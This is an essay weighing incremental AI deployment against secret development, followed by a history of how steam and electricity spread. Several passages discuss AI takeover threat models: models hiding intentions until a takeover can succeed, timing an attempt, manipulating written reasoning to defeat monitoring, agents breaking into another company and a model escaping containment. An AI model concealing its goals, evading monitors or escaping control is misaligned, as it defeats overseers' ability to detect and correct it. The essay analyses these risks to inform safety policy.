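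Good behaviour from an AI that could not take over is weak evidence that lessons from it will hold for one that could. An AI that would certainly fail to take over has little reason to try, whatever its goals, whereas one that would succeed may have a strong reason. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why the book compares this problem to landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions in tests, and NASA seems to have lost the Mars Polar Lander because its engineers did not perfectly anticipate what the lander would meet.

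A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A series of releases would have to provide its lessons during that period. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, expects many such lessons from a long sequence of models with gradually increasing abilities and independence. Developers would only have to apply what they learned from each model to a slightly stronger one, rather than go straight from today's chatbots to a system that could take over the world.

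Barak argues that if alignment methods were failing, AI systems would cause larger and larger accidents well before one could kill everyone. A catastrophe without warning would require every earlier model to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He does not think safety is likely by default, and he expects developers to need better alignment methods than they have now. People could explain away the warnings, but he thinks humanity would then have had many chances and missed them all.

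A reply to Barak describes how the warnings could fail to appear. Suppose AIs above some capability level *X* can reliably hide their intentions, and a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level *Y*. Researchers can then catch and study only AIs below *X*, which are worse at hiding than the later ones. Each release between *X* and *Y* would seem to confirm that the safety methods work. If *Y* is 20 points above *X*, this period lasts two years when the frontier grows by 10 points a year and six months when it grows by 40. Faster progress leaves less time to find another way to detect the deception, and splitting those 20 points into smaller releases does not help.

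Another commenter imagines an AI whose estimated chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. It acts only when the estimate reaches 23%, so it behaves well for 22 days and then abruptly tries to take over, even though it developed gradually. A cautious developer might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points. The AI would then act on day 18, when its real chance was only 18%, and the developer could learn from the attempt if it failed. But if the AI waited until its estimate reached 99%, the same trick would provoke an attempt with a 94% chance of success.

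Barak objects that this example assumes a single AI that cares only about taking over. With many copies running at several companies, some would probably act too early and be caught. This is a good reason to expect warnings from AIs that are careless or disagree with each other, but a weaker one if AIs share goals with their successors, because an early model would then lose less by waiting.

Speed matters even to people who agree with Barak that progress is continuous. One such commenter expected progress to be so fast that no AI would seize its developer's data centre and get caught before another one succeeded for good. If such failed attempts were likely to happen repeatedly, he would expect several chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful. He and Barak therefore disagree mainly about how many failures there will be time to learn from.

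The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. As Barak's view would predict, a serious and visible incident happened long before any AI could take over the world, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the incident also shows that lessons can fail to carry over. Pachocki reports that the agents did not try to manipulate people but took other actions that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. He considers generalising values to new settings the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter models meet situations less and less like their training.

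The tools for checking a model can also become outdated. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so the model has no incentive to disguise it. Pachocki writes that the method is becoming less reliable because newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Newer models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down.

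Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's methods are improving. But he expects further jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, and says progress in alignment may not stay far enough ahead of them. He expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much developers can trust their monitoring, but this will slow them down only if they are willing to wait for that trust before building the next system.

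## The case for holding back until one release

If weak systems teach little about strong ones, a developer loses little by keeping the weak ones in the laboratory. Releasing them would earn money, attract investors and show rivals what is possible, all of which can make dangerous systems arrive sooner. A developer that releases nothing avoids this and has no customers pressing it to ship a system before it is ready. It could build quietly, finish its safety work and then release one system. Supporters of this plan can accept that early releases are useful, as long as they think the releases use up more time than they are worth.

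### Chatbots that use up preparation time

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his 2023 reply to Altman, that chatbots shorten the time left before AI becomes dangerous. He compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and carries on as usual until then. OpenAI's defenders could answer that a chatbot, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, does no harm until AI reaches some dangerous level. Alexander replies that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because the money and research behind them make that level arrive sooner.

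Alexander illustrates this with forecasts from the website Metaculus, where the expected arrival of superintelligence moved from around 2043 to 2031 in about a year. That would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty to learn to control AI, though he thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

He also argues that Altman's reasons do not support OpenAI's pace. To give society time to adjust, a developer would release one system, then wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

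Alexander wrote that many plans were better than either going at full speed or researching in secret and releasing everything at once. But when progress accelerates, his patient kind of gradualism starts to resemble a single release unless development slows too, because each step becomes much larger. Suppose society needs five years to adapt to each system, the low end of Nardo's estimate. A developer that waits that long builds up 50 points of unreleased capability if the frontier grows by 10 points a year, and 200 points if it grows by 40.

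### Reasons to go fast early

Alexander guessed that people at OpenAI had more elaborate reasons for moving fast than Altman's essay gave. He reconstructed three, each based on the idea that using up time now would gain more valuable time later.

One argument is that a careful developer should go as fast as it can to stay ahead, then use its lead to slow down just before dangerous systems arrive. Researchers learn more about controlling dangerous AI from strong systems than from weak ones, so an extra year is worth most at that point. A developer that is two years ahead can slow down for two years before its rivals catch up.

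Alexander doubted that anyone could stay ahead. DeepMind once thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models a few months after OpenAI's, and small start-ups soon had image generators that matched its DALL-E. He thought OpenAI's research had moved everyone forward together without giving anyone a commanding lead.

Acceleration weakens this defence further. If a developer stops when its rivals are 20 points behind, the rivals need two years to catch up at 10 points a year but only six months at 40. A lead saved for the critical moment may therefore give the developer much less time than it expected, unless its own AI systems have widened the lead by then.

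The next defence is about overhang. People could probably cope with an AI somewhat cleverer than they are, with an IQ of 200, say, but perhaps not with one at 1,000, so they want as much time as possible between the two. If human researchers have already found the easy improvements to algorithms, an AI at 200 can get much better only by using more chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to raise $1 billion. But if many easy improvements remain, the AI could find them itself and reach 1,000 on the machines it already has, before anyone notices.

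This is a reason to do research early, but a laboratory can look for better algorithms without selling a chatbot. Selling one may even make the overhang worse, because revenue pays for chips, and the more chips exist when an AI reaches 200, the further it can go by improving its algorithms. Computing power can also grow quickly. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, a Russian-language report from July 2026, describes the chip maker Nvidia's investment in Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. The two companies said the investment would let Safe Superintelligence increase its computing power tenfold within a year, the same multiple as in Alexander's example. But Safe Superintelligence may have started with little computing power, and one company can grow by buying chips that others would have bought.

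The remaining defence of incremental deployment is that early systems can give a warning. People laughed when Bing's chatbot threatened its users, but a stronger AI might do something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone. Governments would then act, and laboratories might agree to stop racing. Such a warning would be far more useful five years before superintelligence than five months before, and going fast now might lengthen the time between the two.

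Alexander did not rebut the overhang and warning arguments separately, but two of his doubts apply to all three defences. He questioned whether a little time later is worth so much time now. By his figures, the forecasts had shortened by twelve years, while the lead in his example regains two, so each late year would have to be worth six early ones. Even if half of the change in the forecasts was overreaction, each would have to be worth three. He also reported that the alignment researchers he had spoken to already had as much work as they could handle with existing systems. They would have preferred to understand those before the next generation came out.

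Alexander also doubted that everyone would behave well at the end, when companies would have to use their lead to work on safety instead of lucrative products, and governments would have to respond sensibly to a crisis. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead, typically once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander welcomed the promise but asked who would decide whether the chance was better than even and whether the rival was careful enough.

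### What happened after ChatGPT

Alexander's prediction that releases would feed a race has held up fairly well where money is concerned. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how ChatGPT's success turned OpenAI from mainly a research lab into a company focused on products and revenue. By November 2025, Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion in total by then.

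It is harder to tell how much of this spending would have happened without ChatGPT. But a developer can evidently attract a great deal of money without selling anything. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which had nothing to sell, at $5 billion in September 2024 and, according to JNS, at $30 billion in its next round, though they might have paid less if ChatGPT had not shown them how large the market was.

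The effect of early releases on capability is even less clear. The acceleration that Epoch AI found began in April 2024, more than 16 months after ChatGPT appeared, and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Earlier releases may have helped fund the research behind those models, but the dates alone don't show that they did.

Anthropic's early history is the closest thing to a test of holding back. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research,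 cites an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year. Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the public's first encounter with such a system by about six months, and then the race began anyway. The delay may have been worthwhile, but the episode suggests that one careful developer cannot keep frontier systems from the public for long when another is close behind and willing to release.

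The restraint may not have lasted either. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. On this account, Anthropic quietly dropped the policy when it released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier. People dispute whether Anthropic ever promised this. Such a policy would also require another developer to release a better model first, so if every careful developer followed it, the least careful developer would decide how fast the public frontier moved.

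Milder versions of the warnings that Alexander described have come. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed some of their work. Nobody knows whether this happened five years or five months before superintelligence. The break-in came out of OpenAI's own testing, so it supports early building and testing more than early release. The public learned of it because the agents attacked another company, and might never have known if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems.

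### A laboratory with nothing to sell

The other main argument for holding back is that a developer without products can put safety first. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024 to try this. The company calls itself the world's first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its founders promised that management overhead and product cycles would not distract the staff, and that the business model would protect safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

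Products create commercial pressure. OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update because users liked it, even though its expert testers had doubts. JNS reports that OpenAI's shift towards products left Sutskever and his team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. A laboratory with no users doesn't have to maximise ratings or meet a launch date.

A company that holds back also has more of its resources left for research. Sutskever told Patel that his company's $3 billion went further than it seemed, because its rivals used much of their computing power to serve customers. They also needed engineers and salespeople for their products, and had many of their researchers develop product features. He said this left them with an amount for research much closer to what his own company had.

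If he is right, the two arguments for holding back partly conflict. Alexander's argument supports withholding systems only if that slows the frontier, but a developer that withholds them can use its chips and staff to push the frontier faster. In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promises to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. The statement does not explain how the company would measure whether safety was ahead, or what it would do if safety fell behind.

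As Stix and colleagues point out, a company also has less reason to make a system safe and reliable when only its staff use it. If the company sells the system, failures damage its reputation and make the product less useful. When a chatbot flattered its users, people complained publicly within days, but a research assistant that flattered its developers about their safety work might not bother anyone.

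The plan also depends on investors who will back the company for a long time without revenue. At the launch, Hetzner (2024) observed in Fortune that the founders had not made clear how they would pay the bills and earn their backers a return. When Patel asked about this in November 2025, Sutskever said that the company was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". He expected an AI that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, in 5 to 20 years.

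By August 2026 the company had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said the company intended to launch its first language model within days. If Globes is right, the plan had postponed commercial pressure for about two years but not removed it.

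### Why Sutskever came to favour showing the system

In November 2025, Sutskever was already having doubts about going straight to superintelligence. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in avoiding what he called the rat race, which forces companies in the market into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change, because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because he saw value in having the most powerful AI out in the world.

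The second reason is about communication. Sutskever said that people may find an essay about what AI will do interesting, but that seeing an AI do those things is "incomparable". He likened imagining future AI to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail. You can talk about it and try to picture it, but then you return to a life in which it isn't true. He thinks most people who work on AI also have trouble imagining what future AI will be like.

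He expected that once AI systems were visibly powerful, fierce competitors would begin to work together on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid". Events in 2026 partly support this, since Amodei reports that policymakers took the danger to computer security seriously only after Claude Mythos Preview appeared. But Anthropic had restricted access to that model, so a company can show people a powerful system without selling it to everyone.

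Acceleration strengthens his reason, because the faster frontier AI advances, the less next year's AI will resemble the one people know, and the harder it will be for them to imagine. A demonstration also goes out of date sooner, so a developer would have to repeat it more often.

Patel offered a different reason for early deployment. He could not think of any engineered product that people had made safer mainly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and corrected them. This argument is good when people survive the failures and can trace them to a cause, but it doesn't answer Soares and Yudkowsky, who worry about a failure that leaves nobody to correct it.

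Sutskever imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to work but knows very little, and who learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. A developer could not finish such a system in the laboratory before a single release, because much of its ability would come from use. Patel added that many copies could learn different jobs at once and combine what they learned. Together they might amount to a superintelligence even if the underlying software never improved.

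With a system like this, each new group of users given access would make the system more capable. Society would get its small steps after the release instead of before it. The developer could control the size of those steps by limiting how many copies worked and which jobs they did. This is perhaps the best version of the straight-shot plan. But the steps would begin with a learner that already matched or surpassed people, so society would get no practice with anything weaker.

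Sutskever hedged about whether his change of mind would alter his company's plans. He also gave some support to the race argument. He said that if one company releases a system based on a new idea, its rivals won't know how it works but will know that something different is possible, "and that is information".

### What only insiders would know

A developer that withholds every intermediate system also keeps the public from knowing what AI can do. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that such secrecy would be disastrous with AGI. In 2025 he guessed that 3 to 9 months typically passed between a frontier capability's first appearance and its announcement. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, being shut down, and rivals racing harder to catch up.

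Kokotajlo's main concern is that too few people would check the system. A few dozen would assess whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, some physicists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to have similar arguments with fewer calculations, because researchers have no equivalent of physics for predicting what goals a neural network will acquire in training. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

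Even if the system were aligned, those few people would control it and could tell it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a less villainous path, in which they fear going on trial for earlier reckless decisions, so they hold on to power and ask the AI how to avoid a trial. Stix and colleagues add that the usual checks on a company would weaken, because regulators work at human speed and employees' strikes or resignations matter less when AI does the work.

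Kokotajlo once accepted the race argument, thinking that openness would intensify competition and that someone would then win by neglecting safety. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

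This argument is convincing about a foreign state with a good intelligence service, but less so about other American companies, which probably can't spy as well and could learn from an announcement that something new is possible. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his conclusions.

His remedy also differs from incremental deployment, because a developer could carry it out without releasing a product. He would have companies publish how their best internal systems score on important tests, explain publicly why they consider them safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. The public would then know what existed without terrorists getting the weights.

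Faster research makes secrecy more serious, because insiders get further ahead in the same number of months. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a third of the computing power to reach the same performance. In their example, AI assistance raises the gain to ninefold a year. Efficiency then triples every six months instead of every year.

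This doubles the rate of progress, rather than tripling it as they say, because two ordinary years also produce a ninefold gain. A true tripling would produce a 27-fold gain each year and fit an ordinary year's progress into four months. Both speeds are plausible now. Cotra calculates that doubling Anthropic's overall pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.

This table shows how many times more efficient a developer's algorithms become during a period of secrecy. The first two rows are for the ends of Kokotajlo's range, and the last is for a two-year straight shot.

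| Length of secrecy | Usual pace | Twice the usual pace | Three times the usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 2 years | 9 | 81 | 729 |

These figures overstate public ignorance if other companies keep releasing systems, because outsiders can then guess roughly what the secretive developer has. They matter most when that developer is well ahead. Outsiders could once also watch for new data centres, but Stix and colleagues warn that rapid gains in software need little new hardware. A laboratory could therefore go through an intelligence explosion without any warning visible to outsiders.

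### Why one release is never the first use

In practice, a developer's own staff use a system before its single large release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and had finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before making it available. Stix and colleagues infer that if Safe Superintelligence kept to its plan, every system it built on the way would stay inside the company, including any that people might regard as AGI.

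Internal use is also among the riskiest uses of an advanced system. A developer may let the system write the code that trains its successor, run experiments on large numbers of chips and read the company's security arrangements. Staff may work with a version that refuses no requests, because researchers often need one. If the system is secretly pursuing its own goals, it could sabotage safety research or hide copies of itself for later use. Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is speculation, since companies publish little about their internal practices. But OpenAI's long-running model got out of its containment during internal use.

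Holding back therefore removes many of the milder uses of AI, such as help with homework and office work, but keeps its use in speeding up AI research. It has the substantial benefit of protecting the public from criminals who would misuse a released model. But it does nothing about the feedback loop in AI research, and makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast that loop is running. A developer could avoid this problem by studying its systems in sealed conditions and refusing to use them for research, but it would then give up the main advantage that might keep it ahead.

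*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties apply mainly once a developer releases a system externally, and that governments and the public can see little of how systems are used internally. A developer that planned one release could do most of its work before those duties applied. Courts might close part of this gap. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most could be read to cover internal deployment, and that some explicitly do.

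Companies may also withhold systems for competitive reasons. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company might gain more by using its best system than by selling it, especially if selling it helped rivals catch up. Stix and colleagues expected this to make companies cut back on releases. So far the leading companies have kept releasing models every few weeks or months, although Anthropic had three newer models in internal use when METR studied it. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is holding back for safety or for competitive advantage.

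### How acceleration affects the choice

Faster AI progress increases the downsides of both policies. A month of secrecy hides 0.8 points of progress when the frontier advances by 10 points a year, and 3.3 points when it advances by 40. If incremental releases speed up the frontier by 30%, they add 3 points a year at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one.

Over two years at the slower pace, complete secrecy hides 20 points and racing adds 6. At the faster pace, both figures are four times as large, at 80 and 24. If the harm from each hidden point and each added point is the same at both speeds, acceleration makes the choice more important without favouring either side.

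The balance changes when something doesn't speed up along with the frontier. People may not adjust any faster, which is why the break-even result favours holding back more as progress accelerates. Outside scrutiny may not speed up either. If journalists, regulators and independent researchers still need as many months to notice a problem and respond, each month of secrecy leaves them further behind, which favours openness.

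The effect of racing looks slightly different when measured in preparation time. If the dangerous level is 80 points away and racing speeds up progress by 30%, the wait shrinks from 8 years to about 6.2 at the slower pace, and from 24 months to about 18.5 at the faster one. Racing removes 23% of the remaining time in both cases. That is fewer months when progress is fast, but people also have fewer months to prepare.

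The case for holding back depends largely on how much another release would speed up a race already under way. Alexander wrote when the race was starting and Kokotajlo when it was well advanced, so both could be right. One more chatbot in 2026 might shorten the time alignment researchers have by days, whereas ChatGPT may have shortened it by years. METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration also suggests that another release would have a limited effect, because a company that released nothing could still use AI in its research. But income from released models helps pay for the chips this research needs. A better estimate would require knowing how much of the companies' research spending comes from customers, how much investors would provide without that income, and how much faster rivals work after a release.

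The harm from secrecy depends on what the developer does with the system it withholds. The frontier advances little during the delay if the developer seals the system off and only studies it, but the gap between insiders and everyone else keeps growing if thousands of copies work on the next system.

How much outsiders can find out also matters, and it is the easiest of these facts to change. A developer that kept its systems off the market but reported their abilities and let in outside researchers would avoid much of the harm of secrecy, though it would give rivals some useful information. Safe Superintelligence has so far chosen secrecy. JNS reports that the company discourages its staff from naming it on LinkedIn and makes job candidates leave their phones in a signal-proof box before an interview.

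## How long earlier technologies took to absorb

The case for incremental deployment assumes a limit to how fast people can adjust, and nobody has measured that limit for AI. The longest record of how people adjust to new technology comes from older technologies. Steam and electricity each took decades to spread, so if gradual arrival protects people, the workers who lived through those changes should have suffered little harm.

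### Polanyi and the enclosures

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the rate of a change can matter as much as its direction, because the damage depends on how fast the change comes compared with how fast people can adjust. His example was the enclosure of land in Tudor England, where landlords fenced off open fields and commons, often for sheep, and evicted the people who farmed there. The Crown repeatedly passed laws against enclosure but never stopped it. Polanyi accepted that enclosure was beneficial in the long run, because enclosed land was worth more and the wool trade created jobs. But he thought the laws had helped by slowing the change until the evicted could find other work.

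This describes the adjustment gap, but it supports slower change rather than smaller steps, because enclosure already happened one village at a time.

Historians doubt parts of the story. Edwin Gay estimated in 1903 that enclosures between 1455 and 1607 covered less than 3% of the land in the counties he studied, so the disaster that Polanyi thought the Crown had averted may have been fairly small. Many villages had also emptied after the Black Death, and their landlords turned to sheep because they could not find tenants. The Crown enforced its laws against enclosure unevenly, and nobody knows how fast enclosure would have spread without them, so their effect is largely a guess.

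Polanyi thought that a later attempt to slow change had done harm. From 1795 many parishes topped up farm workers' wages under what became known as the Speenhamland system, which he blamed for trapping workers in poverty. Economic historians since Mark Blaug in the 1960s have disputed this too, but the system does seem to have slowed people's movement. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, notes that it paid men to stay in the countryside, and rejects Marx's claim that parliamentary enclosures drove workers off the land. A policy that slows a change can therefore also slow the adjustment to it, if it removes people's reason to move.

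### Why steam took so long

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam contributed to the yearly growth of British output per worker by summing the effects of more engines per worker and cheaper steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the real cost of running one horsepower for a year fell from £7.90 to £4.00. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910, this saved about £38 million a year, or 1.8% of national income. Spread over 40 years, cheaper power therefore added about 0.05 percentage points to growth each year.

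Steam's contribution to growth was tiny for a long time. In 1830, British industry had 160,000 horsepower of steam, no more than it got from water, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Steam's contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870 at 0.38 percentage points a year, of which railways supplied 0.26. The working paper version of *Steam as a general purpose technology* puts the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years, and the published version (Crafts 2004) puts it at about 100. Both estimates are reasonable, since the peak began 81 years after Watt's patent and ended 101 years after it.

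Steam engines had to improve before mills widely adopted them. Work that took 30 pounds of coal in the engines before Watt's took 12.5 pounds in his, 5 pounds in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the engines of the early twentieth century. High pressure needed stronger boilers. Cornish tin mines used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there, but textile mills found them worthwhile only after a better boiler was invented in the 1840s. Until then, a mill owner beside a good river often had no reason to switch from water to steam. Steam power cost a Lancashire mill about £20 per horsepower a year in 1830, the same as in 1800.

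Most of the 80- or 100-year delay after Watt therefore reflects how slowly the steam engine improved, and treating all of it as society's adjustment time greatly overstates how long people needed to adjust to a good engine. Once steam locomotives worked well, Britain adopted them quickly. The first major railway opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s the country had about 7,000 miles of track. By 1855 the capital invested in railways was equal to 30% of a year's national income.

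The Cornish mines are also a good example of early use improving a technology. Engineers could develop high-pressure steam engines there, where they were already profitable, decades before they suited the mills. But the engineers were learning how to make engines more efficient, not how steam would affect workers.

### Four decades in which wages hardly rose

Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers in 1845, after decades of rising industrial output. Allen named this period of slow wage growth "Engels' pause". By the estimates he prefers, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

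This table sets Allen's yearly growth rates beside Crafts's estimates for steam, whose periods differ slightly.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage | Steam's contribution to growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% | 0.02 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% | 0.20 until 1850, then 0.38 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% | 0.38 until 1870, then 0.21 |

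Wages were flat when steam added almost nothing to growth and were rising when it added the most. Other inventions, such as mechanical spinning and new ways of making iron, contributed more to growth in the early years. But even with all of them included, output per worker grew more slowly during the worst years of wage stagnation than afterwards. Slow change did not protect workers, and wages could still rise when change was faster.

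Allen's explanation depends on technical progress speeding up. In his model, this progress makes each worker count for more, as if the workforce had grown. He estimates that this "effective" labour per worker grew by 0.4% a year before 1801 and by 1.3% a year over the next three decades. The larger effective workforce needed more machinery, and also more houses, streets and drains because the new jobs were in towns. Employers could not easily make do with less capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution in 1810 at about 0.2, so if capital became 10% more expensive relative to labour, employers would use only about 2% less of it per worker.

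Capital therefore became scarce, and its owners could charge more for it. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, and profits' share of national income rose from 20% to over 40%. Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for new investment came from capitalists, who saved about a fifth of their income, and from landowners, who saved rather less. As profits' share grew, capitalists' savings rose from about 4% of national income to about 8%. Around the middle of the century, capital caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise in line with output.

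This happened without a slowdown in technical progress. Effective labour per worker grew by 1.4% a year from 1831 to 1896, slightly faster than during the pause. In Allen's account, the jump to a higher rate around 1800 hurt workers, and the harm ended because investment eventually rose to match the new rate, which stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that acceleration is dangerous in itself. It also means that a society's speed of adjustment can change, though Britain took about half a century to raise it.

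Allen concludes that it took both fast population growth and the technological shock to hold wages down. When he ran his model without the population growth of the period, wages kept up with output fairly well, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many extra people. Population growth alone was not enough to hold wages down, since it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly.

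The pause was so long that someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before average real wages began to rise. Between 1780 and 1900, output per worker rose by 177% and real wages by 150%, so wages had mostly caught up by the end, but most of the workers who lived through the pause had died by then. They had also lived in badly built towns, because Britain spent as little as it could on housing and sanitation.

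### The dispute over the figures

Gregory Clark, another economic historian, disputes that there was a pause. He calculated that wages rose faster, and output more slowly, than in the series Allen uses, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen replies that Clark improved some parts of the price index behind the wage figures but made others worse. He also objects to Clark's estimate of national income in 1801, which relies on rents from new lettings. In a period of inflation, new tenants pay more than existing ones, so these rents overstate what landlords received on average.

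Allen's more useful reply is that Clark's own wage series also shows a pause, though a milder one. His model fit that series almost as well. The slow growth of wages in the early nineteenth century is therefore better established than its exact rate or who gained from it.

Other historians attribute the pause to high food prices. Poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. From the 1870s, cheap American grain made wages go further. Allen thinks these causes were secondary because his model reproduces the timing of the pause without them. He chose its settings to match how income was divided in 1770 and 1860, but not in the years between, so its fit in those years is a fair test. Still, a model can fit for the wrong reasons, so the other explanations remain possible. If food prices caused much of the pause,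 repealing the Corn Laws sooner would have helped workers more than slowing the adoption of machines.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Electricity spread faster than steam but followed a similar course. New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. By 1930 electricity supplied 80% of the power in manufacturing. Crafts dates electricity's main boost to American growth to about 40 years after the first commercial stations.

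The electric motor was useful from the start, but factories were laid out for steam engines. According to History News Network's summary of David's argument, a steam-powered factory ran off one huge engine, with the floors stacked around it and every machine driven by belts that moved at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the belts, the floors and most of the costs. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this change between 1880 and 1930 and finds that the extra output from the same labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

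An owner with a sound old factory had good reason to put off rebuilding. If factories last 40 years and owners rebuild only when the old one wears out, they replace 2.5% of factories each year, and half are new after 20 years. This is close to the pace David reports, though the 40 years are an assumption. Better motors would not have sped up replacement much, because it depended on the age of the buildings.

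Owners also needed power and money. *Gains from factory electrification*, a study of North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, links delays in electrification to the state of power transmission and financial markets. It also reports that factories near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify, which suggests that many were waiting for a supply they could buy. Owners could not fix this alone, and a power company had little reason to build a line before it had customers.

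*Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that factories that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Average wages rose, unlike in Britain after 1800, but so did the pay premium for skill, and workers received a smaller share of what the factories produced. Better-run factories may have been quicker to electrify, so electricity may not have caused all of the difference.

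When the boost from electricity came in the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, do not think technology alone explains this surge, and compare America with Britain, where electrification took a different course. A country's institutions can evidently affect how much productivity it gains from the same technology.

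The American case gives incremental deployment some support. Owners had to rebuild their factories, and power companies had to string lines, no matter how good the motor was. If inventors had kept electric motors private until 1920 and then released a perfect one, most of this work would have started in 1920.

### Adoption lags across countries

Steam and electricity could be unusual, but *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones faster.

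*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), an earlier version of this work, explains how they estimated adoption dates. They rarely knew when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from how its use grew. Use rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply probably started recently. For steam and motor ships, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They excluded nearly a third of their estimates as implausible because the adoption dates were more than ten years before the technology was invented.

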